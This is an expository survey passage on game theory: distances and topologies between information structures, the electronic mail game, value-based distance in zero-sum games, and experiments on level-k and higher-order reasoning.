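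Kajii and Morris conjectured that the two measures agree once the types have suitable labels. Kambhampati proves this by giving two cells the same label if they overlap by more than half, as Ann's two "low" cells do. For any ε below 1/2, if two structures are within ε of each other in Monderer and Samet's sense, some labelling puts them within ε in Kajii and Morris's. Conversely, if some labelling puts them within ε in Kajii and Morris's sense, they are within (N + 1)ε in Monderer and Samet's, where N is the number of players.

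Both measures are hard to interpret as statements about beliefs, because payoffs can depend on details that reveal the players' types. In the electronic mail game, for example, a sender could earn a higher payoff for investing after exactly ten messages, even though the number of messages has no bearing on whether the investment is sound. Two structures may then count as far apart because payoffs depend on their labels, even if the players' beliefs about the payoff state are the same.

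### Recommendations that reveal nothing

*A Strategic Topology on Information Structures*, by Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and Rafael Veiel, defines information structures without type labels. It fixes finitely many payoff states and a prior over them, and lets payoffs depend only on actions and the payoff state. An information structure is then a common prior over payoff states and belief hierarchies, with no redundant types.

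The definition of equilibrium supplies the correlation that redundant types would otherwise allow. In a belief-invariant Bayes correlated equilibrium, a mediator who knows the state and everyone's types privately recommends an action to each player. Two conditions must hold:

1. No player can gain by disobeying. In an ε-equilibrium, obeying may cost a player at most ε.
2. A player's own recommendation reveals nothing about the state or the other players' types beyond what the player already knew.

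The guessing game shows how this works when each player has only one type and the mediator's recommendations replace the private coins of the two-type space. Player 1 gets 3/5 from D. From U, player 1 gets 1 if player 2 chooses L in state θ or R in state θ′, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the mediator recommends (U, L) or (D, R) with equal probability in θ, and (U, R) or (D, L) with equal probability in θ′. Each player hears each recommendation half the time in either state, so neither learns anything about the state. Player 1 gets 1 by obeying U. After hearing D, player 1 gets 3/5 by obeying and would get 0 by switching to U. Player 2 always gets 0, so has no reason to disobey.

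This equilibrium concept is more restrictive than ICR because all players have the same view of the mediator. In the earlier betting game, no mediator could persuade both players to bet, since they would then share a prior over the state and their actions. According to Bergemann and colleagues, who cite work by Qingmin Liu, ICR corresponds to a version in which players may have different theories of how the recommendations arise.

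There is also a technical reason for using a mediator. Some structures with uncountably many types have no Bayesian Nash equilibrium, not even an approximate one, while a belief-invariant equilibrium always exists. The outcomes of belief-invariant equilibria also depend only on the belief hierarchies, so adding redundant types doesn't change them.

### The almost common knowledge topology

Take two information structures, P and P′. Let T(ε) be the set of combinations of a payoff state and belief hierarchies that are within ε, in the product topology, of combinations possible under P and also of combinations possible under P′. Write Cᵖ(E), as before, for the event that E is common p-belief. The distance between the structures is the smallest ε for which

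P(C¹⁻ᵋ(T(ε))) ≥ 1 − ε and P′(C¹⁻ᵋ(T(ε))) ≥ 1 − ε.

Two information structures are close if, under each of them, the players very likely have approximate common belief that their hierarchies nearly fit either structure. The resulting topology is called the almost common knowledge topology.

The formula depends on which hierarchies are possible but not on how likely they are. Suppose two states are equally likely, and the players either hear the state announced publicly or hear nothing, with a chance that doesn't depend on the state. If the chance of an announcement is 0.5 in one structure and 0.9 in the other, the possible hierarchies are the same and the formula gives a distance of zero. But a player trying to guess the state would be right 75 per cent of the time in the first structure and 95 per cent in the second. The results about outcomes therefore also require the priors themselves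 to be close, a requirement like the one in Kajii and Morris's measure.

The main theorem is that this is the coarsest topology in which equilibrium outcomes are continuous, so any other topology with this property must be at least as fine.

To show that close structures have close outcomes, Bergemann and colleagues start with an equilibrium under P and carry it over to P′. Where there is approximate common belief in T(ε), each type under P′ follows the recommendations given to similar types under P. These types expect others to do the same with probability at least 1 − ε, so they lose little by obeying. The remaining types are unlikely, and the mediator can choose recommendations for them by taking everyone else's play as given.

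To prove the converse, they construct a game that separates any two structures that are not close. Players report their beliefs and also play a coordination game like the electronic mail game. The reports identify types that are possible under P but resemble none under P′. These types may be so rare that their reports hardly affect the outcome, so the game also gives these types a reason to choose a particular action in the coordination game. Under P, that action then spreads by contagion to much more likely types, while under P′ there is an equilibrium in which nobody chooses it.

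The topology also has a simpler description in terms of the strategic topology on single types. Two structures are close if and only if each gives high probability to hierarchies that are strategically close to hierarchies possible under the other. This description doesn't need to mention common belief, because strategic closeness approximately preserves it. A definition based on the product topology has to add the requirement separately, because closeness in that topology doesn't preserve common belief in the same way.

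### Rare bad states and lost messages

The earlier table for the electronic mail game used one number, α, for both the probability of the bad state and the probability that a message gets lost. Suppose instead that the bad state has probability b, and each message still gets lost with probability α. We can compare this structure with one that has the same b but in which both players hear the state announced publicly.

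The receiver r₀, who has received no messages, gives the bad state probability

q = b / (b + (1 − b)α).

If the sender invests whenever the state is good, investing is worth 1 − 3q to r₀. With b = 0.001, the results are:

| Chance that a message gets lost | r₀'s probability of the bad state | Value of investing to r₀ | Can players invest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.97 | Yes |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.73 | Yes |
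| 0.001 | 0.50 | −0.50 | No |
| 0.0001 | 0.91 | −1.73 | No |

Making messages more reliable can make coordination impossible. If one message in ten gets lost, a receiver who hears nothing thinks the message was probably lost and invests anyway. If only one in a thousand gets lost, silence is as likely to mean that the state is bad as that a message was lost, so the receiver stays out. By contagion, every other type then stays out too.

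In the first two rows, s₀ is the sender type who knows that the state is bad. Every other type gives probability at least 1 − q to the state being good and the other player's type not being s₀. The good state is therefore common (1 − q)-belief whenever it occurs, and the distance from the public announcement is at most q. When the state is bad, the players' beliefs are very different in the two structures, but the bad state has probability only 0.001.

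The structures in the last two rows are far apart. With a public announcement, there is an equilibrium in which both players invest with probability 0.999. With messages, nobody invests in any equilibrium, or even in any ε-equilibrium with ε below 0.5. In general, the distance from a public announcement shrinks to zero exactly when b becomes negligible compared with α, so it is not enough for both to be small.

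If α shrinks while b stays fixed, the structures get closer and closer to one another but don't converge to any information structure. In a limit, each sender who knows that the state is good would consider two neighbouring columns of the table equally likely, and so would each receiver with at least one message. Infinitely many columns would then have the same probability, which is impossible if the probabilities sum to 1. Bergemann and colleagues also consider "improper" priors, whose total weight can be infinite, to supply these missing limits.

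### Simple information structures

An information structure is simple if it has finitely many types and no two types of the same player have the same first-order belief. In such a structure, a player's belief about θ identifies the player's type, and so the whole hierarchy. The electronic mail structure is not simple, because it has infinitely many types and every sender type from s₁ onwards is certain of the good state.

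Bergemann and colleagues prove that simple structures are dense in the almost common knowledge topology. They first group similar hierarchies to get a finite structure, then give types with the same first-order belief faint extra signals about θ that separate them. Such a signal cannot change the belief of a type that is already certain of the state, so for the senders, one can first introduce a small doubt about the good state, of a different size for each sender. A later version of the paper, in Veiel's thesis, puts more emphasis on the density of finite structures, which include the simple ones.

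Among information structures with a common prior, simple ones can approximate every equilibrium outcome in any game with bounded payoffs. This density result is consistent with the trade game of Dekel and colleagues, because the disagreeing types in that game have no common prior. It also partly answers the earlier worry that randomly chosen finite models are unrepresentative, since those models are almost always simple. But a property that all simple structures share may fail in general if it depends on unbounded payoffs, such as those from side bets in auctions.

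Simple structures can also replace the mediator. In the guessing game, each player's private coin could shift their belief in θ from 0.5 to 0.501 or 0.499. The types would no longer be redundant, but the players could still correlate their actions almost as before. More generally, every belief-invariant equilibrium outcome is close to the outcome of an approximate Bayesian Nash equilibrium in some nearby simple structure.

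This helps with information design, in which someone chooses what the players will learn. A cautious designer may assume that the players will settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the designer. Often there is then no best structure, because each one can be improved slightly. Bergemann and colleagues show that the designer can still get arbitrarily close to the upper limit on the designer's payoff using only simple structures, provided that every combination of actions is a strict equilibrium in some payoff state.

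### When interests are opposed

The electronic mail game depends on the players' wish to coordinate, which zero-sum games exclude. All equilibria of a zero-sum game give player 1 the same expected payoff, called the value of the game. Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault (2019), in *Value-Based Distance Between the Information Structures*, define the distance between structures u and v as

d(u, v) = sup |val(u, g) − val(v, g)|,

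where g ranges over all finite zero-sum games with payoffs between −1 and 1. This is the most that a player could gain or lose in any such game when one structure replaces the other.

Computing the distance doesn't require solving all these games. A garbling replaces a player's signal with a random one that depends only on the original, so the player can only lose information. Write q₁.u for structure u after garbling player 1's signal, and v.q₂ for v after garbling player 2's. Gensbittel and colleagues prove that

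sup (val(v, g) − val(u, g)) = min ‖q₁.u − v.q₂‖,

where the minimum is over all garblings and ‖·‖ adds up the absolute differences in probability over all combinations of state and signals. The distance d(u, v) is the larger of this number and the one obtained by exchanging u and v.

Garbling player 1's signal in u cannot raise the value, and garbling player 2's signal in v cannot lower it. The value of v therefore exceeds that of u by at most the gap in value between the garbled structures, which cannot exceed the difference in their probabilities. The other half of the theorem is that some game attains this bound.

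For example, suppose two states are equally likely and player 2 knows nothing. In one structure player 1 also knows nothing, and in the other player 1 has a signal that is right with probability 0.8. The closest garbling gives the uninformed player 1 a fair coin flip in place of the signal. The probability of each of the four combinations of state and signal then differs by 0.15 between the structures, so the distance is 0.6. One game that attains this distance pays player 1 +1 for guessing the state correctly and −1 for guessing wrongly. Its value is 0 without the signal and 0.6 with it.

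Information that is useful only when players combine it has no value in these games. Suppose each player sees a fair coin, and the state depends on whether the coins match. Once a garbling erases player 2's coin, player 1's coin is noise, and vice versa. This structure is therefore at distance zero from one with no coins. If combining the coins would help one player, it would hurt the other, who can ignore their own coin.

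Gensbittel and colleagues also find that the difference between approximate knowledge and approximate common knowledge disappears. If each player is very likely to be nearly certain of the true state, the structure is close to one with a public announcement, whatever the players believe about each other's beliefs. For the electronic mail structure, the distance from a public announcement is 2 × min(b, (1 − b)α). The sender knows the state in both structures, so only the receiver's mistakes cause a loss. A receiver who gets no messages can guess either state, and is wrong with probability b or (1 − b)α, depending on the guess. With b = 0.001, the distance is at most 0.002 in every row of the table, including those in which nobody can invest.

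More generally, a sequence of structures with countably many types converges to another such structure under this distance if and only if the belief hierarchies converge in the product topology. The product topology is therefore much better suited to pure conflict than to coordination.

Higher-order beliefs still matter in some zero-sum games. Gensbittel and colleagues construct a sequence of random signals in which the first is correlated with the state and each later one depends on the one before. In the nth structure, player 1 sees the first n odd-numbered signals and player 2 sees the first n even-numbered ones. All the structures from the nth onwards give the players the same beliefs up to order n, yet any two structures in the sequence are at least a fixed positive distance apart. With only one player, more signals would eventually make less and less difference to the value of any given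 decision.

This construction settled the last of three open problems that Mertens posed in 1986. It implies that no finite list of information structures can approximate all the others to within an arbitrarily small error, even for zero-sum games. A designer who does not yet know which game the players will face therefore cannot choose only from a finite list without risking a noticeable loss in some game.

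## Laboratory tests of reasoning about others' beliefs

The contagion arguments in the electronic mail game and in global games assume that players carry out every round of deletion. In experiments, most people behave as if they stop within three rounds. It is harder to tell whether they stop because they can't go further or because they expect others to stop.

### Messages and arrival times

In *Behavioral Game Theory* (2003), Colin Camerer reports an experiment in which subjects played a version of the electronic mail game several times with randomly changing partners. According to Strzalecki, subjects took the risky action more often the more messages they had exchanged. In the early repetitions very few chose the safe action, and nobody did after six or more messages. With experience, subjects waited for more messages before taking the risk, until they wanted more than the experiment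 allowed and coordination broke down.

First-time players behaved as Rubinstein's intuition suggests, and experienced players moved towards the theoretical prediction. Strzalecki suggests that they may have changed their minds about how far others reason, or come to understand the game better. The change may not require high-order reasoning, because players can learn from experience, one step at a time, instead of working through the induction. For example, a sender who takes the risk after two messages and finds that a partner with one message did not will probably wait for three next time.

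The cap on messages makes the results harder to interpret because it allows coordination in the equilibrium that De Jaegher derived. But that equilibrium requires players to wait for every possible message, so it doesn't explain why the early subjects so rarely played safe.

Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, replaced messages with arrival times. Two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10, and each knows only their own time. They want to meet in the canteen if both arrive before 9:00 and go to their offices otherwise. Someone who arrives at 8:50 has time for coffee but thinks the colleague may arrive at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both will arrive before 9:00, but not that the colleague knows this. Arriving another ten minutes earlier adds another order of knowledge.

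The participants were 680 online workers, who played up to ten rounds with a starting bonus of $10, and 122 students, who played up to 30 rounds without real money. A mismatch could cost a player $9.21 in a single round. Two online workers who always went to their offices and said they were certain of matching would have kept $9.80 each. The online workers actually kept $2.36 on average, and only 46 of their 340 pairs finished all ten rounds with money left. Participants chose the canteen about 90 per cent of the time at 8:40 and about half the time at 8:50, and these rates hardly changed over the rounds.

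The losses alone don't show that people reasoned badly. A player who goes to the office while the colleague goes to the canteen also loses money, so the office is not a safe choice like staying out of the investment game. Given how others played, someone who arrived at 8:40 and went to the canteen would match about three quarters of the time, so even a perfect reasoner would have gone there. Going to the canteen after any arrival before 9:00 is also a best response to a colleague who does the same. Even at 8:50, when either choice fails half the time, meeting in the canteen costs slightly less than both going to the office. Deletion therefore doesn't rule out the canteen.

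Participants' later answers are better evidence of limited reasoning. Bolander and colleagues asked what time it would be safe to go to the canteen if the two players could agree on a time beforehand. About three quarters named a time from 8:30 to 8:50, and fewer than 4 per cent answered correctly that no such time exists. Doubts about the other player's reasoning can hardly explain this mistake, since the question allows the two to agree. 89 per cent also thought that someone arriving at 8:10 would have common knowledge that both had arrived before 9:00, although some may have understood "common knowledge" in its everyday sense.

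### Models of players who stop reasoning

Rosemarie Nagel introduced the level-k model to explain her 1995 experiments with the beauty contest. Level-0 players don't reason about others and usually choose at random. Level-1 players best respond to level 0, level-2 players to level 1, and so on. If many players each try to guess two thirds of the average guess, level-0 players average 50, and players at levels 1, 2 and 3 choose 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8.

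In a cognitive hierarchy model, each player instead believes that the others are spread over all lower levels, in proportion to their actual numbers. These numbers usually follow a Poisson distribution. If the average level is 1.5, a level-2 player thinks 40 per cent of the others are at level 0 and 60 per cent at level 1, and so chooses 26.7. A level-3 player chooses 23.9. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) combines both models in one formula, in which a level-k player gives each lower level h a weight proportional to pᵏ⁻ʰf(h), where f(h) is the actual share of level-h players. Setting p = 1 gives the cognitive hierarchy model, and as p approaches 0, all the weight moves to level k − 1, which gives the level-k model.

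The two models make very different predictions in the electronic mail game. Strzalecki assumes that level-0 players always invest. With α = 0.1 and the usual gain of 1 and loss of 2, a level-1 receiver stays out if no messages arrive, because the state is probably bad, but invests after any message. A level-2 sender who has sent one message assigns probability 0.526 to the receiver having none. In the level-k model, this sender is certain that the receiver is level 1, so investing has an expected payoff of −0.58 and the sender stays out. Each higher level adds a step to this reasoning, and a level-20 sender invests only after sending more than ten messages.

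In the cognitive hierarchy model with an average level of 1.5, the same level-2 sender thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the receiver is level 0 and will invest regardless. The probability of investing alone is therefore 0.526 × 0.6, or 0.32, just under the threshold of one third at which investing stops being worthwhile. Senders of level 3 and above still stay out after one message, but they make up only 19 per cent of players. Receivers of every level therefore invest after one message, and senders of every level invest after two.

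Strzalecki's general result about coordination requires that high-level players don't put too much probability on the levels just below their own. If there are any players who reason without limit, they must make up less than a third of the population and know this.

The result also depends on what level-0 players do. If they always stay out, everyone else can too. If they toss a coin, as in many applications of these models, investing is worth at most 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 to a level-1 player, who therefore stays out, as do all higher levels. Strzalecki's explanation thus requires people both to stop reasoning at some point and to start by assuming that others will try to coordinate.

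Cianciaruso and Germano (2011), in *Quotient Spaces of Boundedly Rational Types*, change the type space instead. They merge types whose beliefs agree up to a chosen order, and each player acts on the average belief of the merged group. If the sender tracks four orders of belief and the receiver tracks more, the sender can tell whether they have sent zero, one, two, or at least three messages, but can't tell three from any larger number. As in Dulleck's model, where players confuse large numbers of messages, both can then invest once their counts reach three.

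Dulleck assumed this confusion, while Cianciaruso and Germano derive it from a limit on orders of belief, so their method also applies to games without messages. Their players still assign ordinary probabilities, unlike Kets's finite-depth players. They point out that their equilibrium fits the early rounds in Camerer's data, but it doesn't explain why players waited for more messages in later rounds.

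### Counting steps with ring games

In a beauty contest, a researcher can infer a player's level only by assuming what level 0 does. Kneeland (2015) avoided this assumption in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* by using ring games. In a ring of four players, the payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 each depend on the player's own action and the next player's. Player 4 has a dominant action. Each subject played all four positions in two rings that differed only in player 4's payoffs, for a total of eight games.

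A rational subject in position 4 chooses the dominant action in each ring. A subject in position 3 has the same payoffs in both rings, and has a reason to switch actions only if they believe that player 4 is rational. To switch correctly, a subject in position 2 needs one more order of belief than a subject in position 3, and a subject in position 1 needs two more. The design assumes that subjects who reason only a few steps don't respond to payoffs further along the ring.

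In an experiment with a ring of four players, Kneeland classified 93 per cent of subjects as rational and 71 per cent as also believing others to be rational. Only 44 per cent also believed that others hold this belief, and 22 per cent reasoned at least one order further. In the electronic mail game, the second round of deletion rules out investing for a sender who has sent one message, and the fourth rules it out for a sender who has sent two. If people reasoned equally far in both games, 71 per cent could work out that a sender who has sent one message should not invest, but only 22 per cent could do so for a sender who has sent two. Deletion takes twenty rounds to reach a sender who has sent ten messages, and an experiment with a ring of four players can't measure how many people would reason that far.

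It is doubtful that people reason equally far in different games. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) warn that the choice of game can distort a subject's measured order of rationality, and an earlier version of their study found a correlation of only 0.10 between ring games and beauty contests. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.02 between choices in a beauty contest and in an "11–20" game, where players try to stay exactly one step ahead of each other. Subjects also sent messages to a teammate, with a financial incentive to make them informative, and these messages were somewhat stable across the two games. Choices alone may therefore understate how consistently people reason.

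### Limited ability or doubt about others

Someone who can reason ten steps but expects others to reason only one will stop after two. A choice that fits a low level therefore gives only a lower bound on reasoning ability. *Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability* (Liu, 2024) shows that even a perfect fit to the cognitive hierarchy model doesn't establish that players' reasoning is limited. Players with infinite belief hierarchies and common belief in rationality make the same choices if they all take for granted that each type expects to face only lower types, and that the lowest type chooses at random because its payoff is constant.

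Chen, Fong and Lin (2023), in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, tried to remove subjects' doubt about their opponents' rationality by telling them that they were playing against fully rational computers. In another treatment, the opponents' moves came from earlier human players. The subjects played ring games and two-player guessing games in both treatments. They showed higher levels of rationality against the computers, so doubt about others had lowered the levels some of them showed against the human choices. Against the computers, about 38 per cent had the same level in both kinds of game, 6 percentage points more than expected if the two levels were unrelated. Against the human choices, the agreement was no better than chance.

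Many subjects still fell short of equilibrium against the computers, which suggests that their own reasoning ability was also limited. Chen, Fong and Lin review other evidence of this. Ciril Bosch-Rosa and Thomas Meissner had each subject play both sides of a two-player guessing game and collect both payoffs. Subjects had no opponent whose reasoning they could doubt, yet 69 per cent failed to choose the best pair of numbers. Jin (2021) used ring games in which players move in sequence, and estimated that ability limited about half of the subjects who had reached the second or third order of rationality.

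The guessing contests in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) suggest that responding to a given belief is much easier than working out what to believe. When given a belief about the other players' choices, 59 of the 72 subjects chose the best response to it. But only 12 met all three of the study's conditions for high strategic ability, which also tested whether subjects' own predictions and choices were consistent.

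In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) asked subjects for their strategy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and their beliefs about others' strategies. They classified a substantial share of subjects as level 1 or level 2, and found that cognitive ability and experience predicted higher levels. Asking for beliefs helps show whether a player is responding to an expectation or choosing without one, but not how far the player could have reasoned against a cleverer opponent.

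### Public and private signals in a speculative attack

Global games provide a test in which players don't need to think about messages or levels. In *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) compared groups in which everyone saw the payoff state, Y, with groups in which each player saw a private signal of it. An earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), describes 25 sessions with 15 students each, in Frankfurt and Barcelona. Y was equally likely to be any number from 10 to 90, and private signals were within 10 of Y. A safe action paid 20 in one half of each session and 50 in the other. A risky action, representing an attack on a currency, paid Y if enough players chose it and nothing otherwise. In most sessions the number required was (80 − Y)/4, rounded up, so an attack at Y = 40 needed ten players.

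Subjects made ten decisions in each of 16 rounds. In an average round, 92 per cent of inexperienced subjects chose in line with a sensible threshold, attacking above some number and playing safe below it. The sessions with the rule above gave these results:

| | Safe action pays 20 | Safe action pays 50 |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold with the highest payoffs, public information** | 20 | 50 |
| **Predicted threshold, private signals** | 41.8 | 66.0 |
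| **Average threshold, public information** | 37.8 | 52.6 |
| **Average threshold, private signals** | 42.0 | 57.0 |

With public information, both actions are rationalizable at every state from the safe payoff up to 76. With private signals, only one threshold is an equilibrium. Yet private signals raised the average threshold by only about 4 points. This is compatible with the theory, because the threshold predicted for private signals is also rationalizable with public information. In the last column, where the safe action paid 50, subjects with private signals attacked from 57 on average instead of the predicted 66, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. Risk aversion can't explain this, because it would have made them more cautious.

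A much simpler belief fits the sessions with public information well. A player who thinks that each of the others will attack with probability 2/3 should attack at values of 40 or more in one case and 52 or more in the other. Heinemann and colleagues chose this probability after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested on new data. Still, a guess about what others will do, without any beliefs about their beliefs, can produce the observed thresholds. The theory was better at predicting the direction of changes. Subjects became more cautious when the safe payoff rose, and bolder when an attack needed fewer players to succeed.

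The experiment doesn't isolate high-order beliefs, because signals with errors of up to 10 also make players less sure of the payoff. A closer test would use errors so small that this uncertainty hardly mattered, and compare the thresholds with those under public information. An experiment by Antonio Cabrales, Nagel and Roc Armenter found no significant difference between public and private information, but it had only five possible states, which may have been too few to reveal a small effect.

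### If only the first few orders matter

If players carry out at most four rounds of deletion, their behaviour depends only on their first four orders of belief. A sender in the electronic mail game who has sent three messages can then invest, just like one with common certainty of the good state, because investing wouldn't be deleted for that sender until the sixth round. Behaviour therefore no longer jumps at the limit.

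The same holds if the number of rounds varies from game to game but is always finite. Yi-Chun Chen and colleagues proved their bound on tolerances one round at a time, so small changes in the first k orders of belief only slightly affect the tolerance an action needs to survive k rounds. Types that converge in the product topology would therefore come to behave alike in every game, and the strategic topology would separate types that no experiment could tell apart. Strzalecki recommends resolving Rubinstein's paradox this way. The structure theorem implies that the new theory of play must sometimes allow actions that are not rationalizable, such as investing after ten messages.

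Measured depth of reasoning varies with the game and the opponent, and Camerer's subjects moved towards the full deletion as they gained experience, so the experiments don't support a fixed limit of four rounds or any other number. The product topology therefore seems better suited to people facing an unfamiliar game, such as bidders in a newly designed auction, and the strategic topology to experienced players. A researcher who doesn't know how experienced the players will be can safely use the strategic topology, because types that converge in it also converge in the product topology and so behave alike even if reasoning stops early. However, the strategic topology may treat types as far apart when inexperienced players of those types would behave the same.
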